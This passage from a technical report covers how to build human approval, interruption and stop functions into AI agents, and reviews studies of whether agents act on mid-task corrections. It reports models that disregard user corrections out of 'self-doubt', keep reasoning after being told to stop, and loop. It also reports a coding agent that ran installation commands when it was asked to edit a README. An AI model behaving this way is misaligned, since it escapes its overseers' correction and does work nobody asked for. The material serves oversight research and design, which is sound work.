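It is safer to allow one pause per node and put each payment or email in its own node. The model call should also be in a separate node. If the node that asks for approval also writes the draft, resuming makes the model write a new draft, and the agent may send a version that nobody has read.

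After a pause inside a nested workflow, LangGraph restarts both the inner node that paused and the outer node that called the workflow. A payment in the outer node could therefore go out twice, and the cause can be hard to spot when the pause is in a different file.

Retries and pauses also interfere with each other. Suppose a node tries the upload three times and then asks for the field name. After the answer, it repeats the three bad requests before it reaches the correction, so it sends seven requests in total instead of four. Retry code that catches every exception keeps the question from reaching the person, because LangGraph pauses a node by raising an exception, the signal that programs also use for errors. The retry code may then count the pause as another failed attempt.

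### Giving each action a key

Even a payment in its own node can happen twice. If the program crashes after the bank has accepted the payment but before LangGraph has saved the node's result, LangGraph runs the node again when it recovers. An idempotency key prevents this second payment too.

The developer can keep the key the same after a restart by creating it in an earlier node, so that the checkpoint saves it, or by building it from the payment details. The invoice number alone may not be enough, because if a customer pays an invoice in two instalments, the bank will ignore the second instalment unless it has its own key.

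LangChain's example of a repeatable action is a database command that updates a user's record if it exists and creates it if not. Running the command twice still leaves only one record. Many email services have no such protection against duplicates, so the developer has to keep a list of sent messages and check it before sending each one. Some payment services use keys to identify repeated requests but delete them after a day or so. After a longer pause, the agent should check for an existing payment before sending a new one.

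### When the facts have changed

Suppose an agent asks on Friday for permission to buy ten train tickets at $90 each. A manager approves on Monday, when the tickets cost $120 each. If the price lookup comes before the pause in the same node, restarting the node fetches the new price, and the agent spends $1,200 although the manager approved $900.

A sensible default is to save the facts the person saw, look them up again after the pause, and ask again if they have changed enough to matter. This requires an extra lookup for every approval and sometimes a second wait. The manager can make a second wait less likely by approving a limit, such as "up to $1,000", instead of an exact price.

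A changed list can be worse than a changed price. When a node asks several questions, LangGraph matches the saved answers to them by position. Suppose a node reads a list of unpaid invoices, A, B and C, and asks about each one. The person approves A, and the node restarts and pauses at B. Before the person answers, a colleague pays A by hand, which takes it off the list. The person then refuses B. The node restarts with only B and C on the list, so it applies the approval for A to B and the refusal for B to C, and the agent pays B even though the person refused it. LangChain warns developers not to build such loops. When questions come from parallel branches, LangGraph gives each one an ID, which the program can use to match it with the right answer.

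People can also correct the saved facts. LangGraph lets a program edit a paused run's state, which creates a new checkpoint and leaves the old one intact. But if the developer has set up a field to collect values, the edit adds to the field instead of replacing what is there. Correcting a supplier's bank account in such a field would leave the wrong account next to the right one.

### Locks

Programs often lock a record while they work on it so nobody else can change it. An agent that locks a ledger entry at 6 PM and then waits for an answer until 8 AM keeps everyone else from changing that entry for 14 hours. Some locks end when the node stops, but a lock stored only as a mark in the database, such as "in use by agent", stays until something removes it.

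By default, the agent should release every lock before it pauses and save the record's version number. When it resumes, it locks the record again and compares the version numbers. If they match, nobody has changed the record and the agent can continue. Otherwise it has to redo its work on the new version. This is usually less disruptive than locking the accounts department out overnight. If a colleague has a 1% chance of editing the record in any given hour, the agent will have to redo its ledger entry after about 13% of 14-hour pauses (1 − 0.99^14).

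Saving state and waiting for a person doesn't work for things that someone else could take in the meantime, such as the last hotel room. The agent needs a reservation that expires at a set time, and the question to the person should include that time. The hotel may charge for holding the room.

### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely, so a question to someone who has left the company could stay open for years. The developer needs a timer that runs outside the paused run. For a routine invoice, the timer might send a reminder after an hour, ask a second person after four hours and close the question after a day. If each person had an 80% chance of answering, asking a second person would cut the share of unanswered questions from 20% to 4%. The real improvement would be smaller, since both people may be away on the same public holiday.

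If nobody answers in time, the agent should by default skip the action and report that it was skipped. It should never treat silence as approval. Some invoices will then be paid late, which may mean losing a discount or paying a late fee. If skipping an action is dangerous, as with renewing the certificate that keeps a website working, the developer should have the agent ask well before the deadline and should choose the fallback with the people responsible.

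When a request expires, the timer should resume the run with the answer "no reply", so that the agent skips the invoice and continues. If the timer only notifies someone that the request has expired, the checkpoint is still there, and a late "yes" can resume the run after a colleague has already paid. Because the timer and the person might answer at the same moment, the program should queue answers for each thread ID and accept only the first.

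### Temporal's Signals

Temporal, a platform for long-running programs called workflows, lets people send messages to a workflow that hasn't requested input. A Signal changes the running workflow, but the sender gets no response or error. An Update also changes it, and the sender can wait for a result. A Query only reads its current state. In an example from Temporal's *Workflow message passing*, a driver scans a barcode as a parcel leaves the warehouse, which sends a Signal to the workflow that tracks the shipment. One workflow can also signal another, according to Temporal's *Sending Signals, Queries, & Updates*, so a supervising program could send Signals in place of a person.

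If the upload ran on Temporal, someone on call could use a Query to see how many attempts had failed, then an Update to change the field name. An Update is better than a Signal here because the person learns whether the workflow accepted the correction. After a Signal, they would have to check separately. Summer Yue had a similar problem when she could not tell what her messages to OpenClaw had done.

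A Signal doesn't pause anything by itself, so the programmer has to write the code that responds to it. The programmer can also make the workflow wait for a Signal until a deadline, which produces much the same result as LangGraph's interrupt with an external timer.

Temporal also reruns a workflow's code from the beginning after a crash, but it reads the results of completed actions from a log instead of repeating them. If a payment finishes before the workflow asks a person a question, the payment isn't sent again when the answer arrives. Temporal may still repeat a payment if the crash happens after the payment but before the log entry, so payments need idempotency keys there too.

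### Input-required in the Agent2Agent protocol

When one company's agent gives work to another company's agent, the first can't access the second's checkpoints. Google published a standard for such handovers, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the calling agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. It gets a task ID and the states the task passes through.

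One of those states is "input-required", which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines as an interrupted state in which the agent needs more input from the user to proceed. A separate state, "auth-required", covers a missing login. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a call to another agent returns by default when the task ends or reaches one of these two states, so the caller doesn't have to keep checking for a question. The caller then sends the answer with the same task ID.

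A2A handles late answers fairly well. If the task has already finished or been cancelled, a new message produces an error, so the person learns that the answer came too late. A supervising program can also list all tasks in the input-required state, which makes forgotten questions easier to find.

The calling software still has to check for the question. Ghumare describes a sample program that follows a task's updates and checks for four final states: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. An unattended program that checked only for those four could leave a question unread while each agent waits for the other. Ghumare also tells developers to expect duplicate notifications, so the software should check whether it has already alerted someone before alerting them again.

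The other agent decides when to enter the input-required state. An agent stuck on a failing upload would normally stay in the "working" state, so from outside it would look the same as an agent making progress. The caller can cancel the task, but the protocol doesn't let it see the repeated calls that would justify cancelling.

### The stop function in EU law

In the systems described so far, the developer decides whether a person can interrupt the agent. EU law will require this option for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's text on human oversight as amended in 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

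The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a program that ranks job applications won't necessarily need the same stop function as a surgical robot. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specifies measures for the organisation that uses it. The overseers must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies and override or reverse its output.

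Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. Killing a program is the fastest way to stop it, but it can leave a payment unrecorded in the ledger. Recording the payment first would be safer, if that takes seconds rather than hours. LangGraph's interrupt lets developers halt a program at a clean point, but it probably wouldn't meet Article 14's requirement on its own, because an overseer can't trigger it whenever they choose.

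Many of the agents discussed here would fall outside the rule. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including sorting CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. An agent that rejects loan applications would resemble these uses, but one that tidies an inbox or uploads reports would not.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the rules. By October 2026, only the standard on quality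 management had been published, so developers who build a stop function now have to judge for themselves what counts as a safe halt.

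## Tests of whether models act on a mid-task correction

Summer Yue's messages may not have reached the model in time. Several research groups have tested what models do when a correction does arrive. They sent messages to agents partway through a task and counted how many agents finished it correctly.

### One missing detail in 165 web tasks

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes InterruptBench, the test closest to ordinary use. It uses 165 hand-checked tasks from WebArena, the set of simulated websites that MIRAGE-Bench also used. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task so that the first request was wrong or incomplete and a later message fixed it. The later message supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects a wrong one (a revision) or drops an unnecessary condition (a retraction).

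In one addition, the user asks how walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University compare, then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, also in Pittsburgh. In one run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the times.

To decide when to send the message, the researchers first let the agent finish without it and counted the actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that number, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth. For comparison, they also scored the first run, in which the agent never received the message, against the final request.

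When the message was an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions of the message and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%, and the three open-weight models ended between 22% and 30%. Most successes therefore came quickly, and Opus completed only about one in ten of its remaining tasks between actions 10 and 30.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed without the message and with it, calculated from the published counts.

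| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Revisions made the biggest difference because an agent with a wrong date or product almost never reaches the right answer by accident, while an agent with an unnecessary condition sometimes does.

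Even Opus failed nearly half the tasks after a correction, but some of these tasks are hard for it in any case, so the failure rate doesn't show how often it ignored the correction. Giving the agent the complete request from the start would help separate ignored corrections from task difficulty, but Zou and colleagues compare the interrupted runs only with runs that never got the correction.

### When a correction does harm

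Each interrupted run is paired with a run that received no message, so the pairs also show how often a message turned success into failure. Across the six models, there were 990 pairs with additions. The run without the message succeeded in 105 of them, and in 20 of those 105, about a fifth, the run with the message failed. The share is similar when revisions and retractions are included (70 of 335). Some of these failures may be chance, since a model can succeed on one try and fail on the next, but correcting an agent that would have succeeded anyway seems to carry some risk.

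| Without the message | With the message | Pairs (additions) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | 614 |
| Failed | Succeeded | 271 |
| Succeeded | Succeeded | 85 |
| Succeeded | Failed | 20 |

The additions hardly changed the average number of actions, but most models wrote more. Haiku's output grew by about 1,700 tokens per run, or 44%, and Opus's by about 140, or 8%. For every model except Mistral, the largest part of the increase came from runs that failed both with and without the message, and for Haiku these runs accounted for 93% of it. The runs that used the most actions and tokens were often those that succeeded without the message but failed with it. Sonnet had only four of these, but they took an average of 22 more actions and 8,600 more tokens than the matching runs without the message.

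### Several messages, and later ones

Zou and colleagues also split the necessary information across up to three messages of mixed kinds. Opus completed 5% of these tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. Mistral reached only 14% with all three. Each message contained something the agent needed, so the rise doesn't show that repeating the same correction would help.

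DeepSeek's success rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third message. The researchers suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop amounts to only one of the 165 tasks.

They then sent the message after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original run. Opus did worst with the earliest message (47%) and about equally well with the other three (55% to 57%). Sonnet fell from 47% with the earliest message to 42% with the latest, and Qwen3 fell from 32% to 28%. The paper concludes that large models can reuse the work they have done, while smaller ones are hindered by it. The evidence for the smaller models is shaky because three of Haiku's four rows in the timing table are identical to DeepSeek's, down to the result for each website, and one of Mistral's is identical to Qwen3's, which looks like a copying error.

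### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A web agent usually receives a message between two actions, but a reasoning model can spend minutes thinking before it acts. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues interrupted models during that thinking in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026). They first posted the study in October 2025, and its main results come from open-weight models of that year: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2.

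The tasks were programming problems and mathematics problems from school and competitions. The researchers recorded how long a model reasoned about each problem, cut the reasoning off between 10% and 90% of that length, and inserted a message. Some messages limited the time, telling the model to answer immediately or to hurry up. Others changed the problem, for instance by correcting a number in it.

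When new information arrived late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60%. Wu and colleagues describe three patterns of failure:

- Reasoning leakage: told to answer at once, the model keeps reasoning inside its answer, which can become ten times as long. In programming tasks, it put the reasoning into comments in the code.
- Panic: told to hurry, the model breaks off its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer. This cost up to 30% of accuracy on the harder tasks.
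- Self-doubt: given a correction, the model questions whether the correction is right and goes on with the original problem.

Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after corrections, though GPT-OSS showed little of it. In one example, a programming problem has a jury score each band from 0 to y, and the correction changes the range to 1 to y. The model quotes the correction, goes back to the original wording and wavers between the two.

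The researchers tried surrounding the correction with a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to change its reasoning. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. Ending the reasoning and sending the correction as an ordinary user message worked slightly less well than the added sentences but better than inserting the correction alone. This method is also closer to how OpenClaw delivers a message at a tool boundary, so the 60% figure probably overstates the danger for such agents.

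Continuing after a correction usually took less reasoning than starting again. In programming tasks, GPT-OSS's total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the original amount, even when the correction came very late. Starting over after completing 90% of the reasoning would have brought the total to about 190%.

Providers of closed models don't let outsiders edit the models' reasoning, so Wu and colleagues could only imitate the test on GPT-5.4 Mini by having it write its reasoning as part of the answer. All three patterns appeared there too. However, the study covers only single answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so it doesn't test whether a model can fix a half-finished web form or other partly completed action.

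### Newer models

In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 181 web tasks. They sent each message when the agent reached a certain stage, such as seeing the first list of flights, so that fast and slow agents received it at the same point in the work. Some messages were conditional. For example, the user would accept an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

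The five models fully completed between 28% and 43% of the tasks, with Opus 5.5 at 37%. These rates can't be compared with those from InterruptBench, because the tasks differ and each has about seven requirements, and missing one counts as failure. A more useful measure here is how often the agent's next few steps fitted the new instruction, which was between 67% and 69% for every model. About a third of the messages therefore had no suitable effect straight away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the results and also had the highest success rate, which makes the ranking less reliable.

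Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found that rewriting the instruction without resetting the browser improved the results, while resetting the browser made them worse. The agent's progress on the page is therefore worth keeping, though old instructions may interfere with its work.

### Messages to agents that are already repeating themselves

In all of these tests, the agent is working normally when the message arrives, and the message tells it something new. By contrast, the agent with the failing upload has a context full of its own failed requests, and the person may have nothing new to tell it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, includes one in which a user asked for an update to a project's README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word.

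*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) examines a case closer to that of a stuck agent. The paper's software, ToolPulse, adds a message when a coding agent makes the same call three times in a row. It added 164 messages, spread across 34 of the 1,080 runs. The agent switched to a different action immediately after 80 of the messages, but in 60 of those cases it began repeating itself again later in the task, so only 20 messages (12%) had a lasting effect.

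ToolPulse seemed to do much better with repeated errors. When an agent got the same error twice without changing anything in between, a message led to a real change of approach in 100 of 110 cases. But the model that judged these cases looked only at the next three steps, while the 12% figure covers the rest of the run.

The researchers compared four kinds of message. A plain statement of what the agent was doing led to a useful change in 68% of cases across all the problems ToolPulse detects. Adding fixed advice lowered this to 59%, and adding advice that a small model wrote for the situation lowered it to 56%. Putting the reminder and the tool's output into a structured format had the lowest rate, 53%.

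*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), supports the opposite conclusion about tailored advice. Their system, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to detect loops, long stretches without progress and skipped steps, then asks a second model for advice on the next step. The table gives the share of programming problems each agent solved on a difficult benchmark.

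| Agent's model | No message | Stock advice | Tailored advice | New run with a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 25% | 34% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 19% | 28% | 18% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 54% | 58% | 50% |

The most likely reason for the difference is that LivePlan's advisers were stronger models than the agents they advised, while ToolPulse used a small, fast model. Some of LivePlan's gain may come from the stronger model's programming skill, although a person who steps in often knows more than the agent too. In every run LivePlan rescued, the first message also came early, in the first third of the work, well before an overnight alert would bring a person to the screen.

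In the runs in the last column, a model reviewed a finished run, wrote a new plan and had the agent start again. Such detailed instructions can mislead the agent. In one case, the plan named a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it.

*Wink*, a paper from Meta (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026), reports the highest recovery rate. When agents had a reasoning problem, a category that consists of loops, and received one automatic message, they recovered in 94% of cases. That figure leaves out every run that needed a second message, so it excludes the loops that were hardest to break. Meta also ran a 15-day trial with the system switched on for half the traffic. That half had fewer failed tool calls and fewer interventions by engineers, which is good evidence that the messages help overall. However, the trial covered several kinds of misbehaviour and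 doesn't isolate the effect on loops.

Neither ToolPulse, with its 12%, nor Meta, with its 94%, reports how many loops would have ended without a message. In a small pilot for ToolPulse, when one model received no messages, it repeated its previous call only three times and changed course by itself each time. The messages also had little effect on how many bugs the agents fixed, which was 101 of 270 without messages and between 99 and 105 with them, depending on the kind of message.

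### An experiment with agents already in a loop

No test has sent a person's correction to agents already in a loop and compared the results with sending nothing. Gemini was persuaded in the AI Village, but that was a single case with no comparison.

Researchers could plant a fault in otherwise ordinary tasks, such as the document store's unexplained rejection of a wrong field name. Some agents would find the right name, and others would get stuck. Once an agent had sent the same failing request six times, the software would save its context and files. From that one saved point, the researchers would start five separate continuations:

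| Condition | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| No message | Nothing; it continues |
| Bare stop | "Stop." |
| Diagnosis | "You have sent this request six times with the same error. The field is called file, not document." |
| Clean restart | The original task, with no record of the failures |
| Clean restart with the diagnosis | The original task and the correct field name |

The fifth condition is needed because the diagnosis contains the answer and the clean restart doesn't. If the agent did better with the diagnosis than after the restart, it could simply be because it had learned the field name. Comparing the third condition with the fifth would show whether the record of failures itself hurts performance. If it does, a person who knows the answer would do better to start a new run than to steer the current one.

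Earlier results give reasons both for restarting an agent after a correction and for keeping its history. In Gumaan's tests, small models tended to copy failed calls from their context, which favours a restart, but deleting the failures made one of them repeat itself more. *GitHarness* (2026) describes the same dilemma when requirements change, because keeping the full history carries outdated material forward, while restarting discards work that the agent could reuse.

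The restarted agent should keep its files, since resetting the browser did harm in DynaRev. *DUPLEX* (2026) describes a coding agent that instead restores both its context and the code from an earlier point when it stops making progress. That makes sense if the failed attempts have damaged the code, and researchers could test this approach separately.

The wording of the diagnosis matters too. *CANDID* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses a recovery note that lists the evidence of the loop, actions to avoid and some directions to try. It also forbids the agent to declare the task finished while it is recovering. That rule would be wrong for a denied permission, so the experiment should include some faults that no request can fix.

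The researchers would need to record at least four things: whether the agent repeats the failed request in its next ten actions, whether it does so later in the run, whether it completes the task or truthfully reports that it can't, and how many tokens it uses. The second measure is there to catch relapses like those in ToolPulse. The bare stop needs its own standard for success, because an agent that obeys it will make no more calls and won't finish the task.

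The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of the loops end without any message and a diagnosis raises this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need about

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167

loops in each condition. Identical calls occurred in only 34 of ToolPulse's 1,080 runs, so collecting that many natural loops would take more than 5,000 runs. Planted faults would make this much cheaper. Starting all five continuations from the same saved points also means that 167 loops would be enough for the whole experiment, provided that they come from many different tasks.

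Researchers could run the same test on agents saved after three, six and twelve failures. If a diagnosis worked well after three failures but poorly after twelve, a slow response to an alert would waste calls and also make the agent harder to correct.

A weakness of planted faults is that the researchers know the cause, while someone answering a real alert at night may wrongly tell the agent that the field is called "attachment". A sixth condition could send that wrong name as confidently as a correct one. An agent that tried the name once and reported the new failure would waste one request, but an agent that trusted the person completely might start a second loop.
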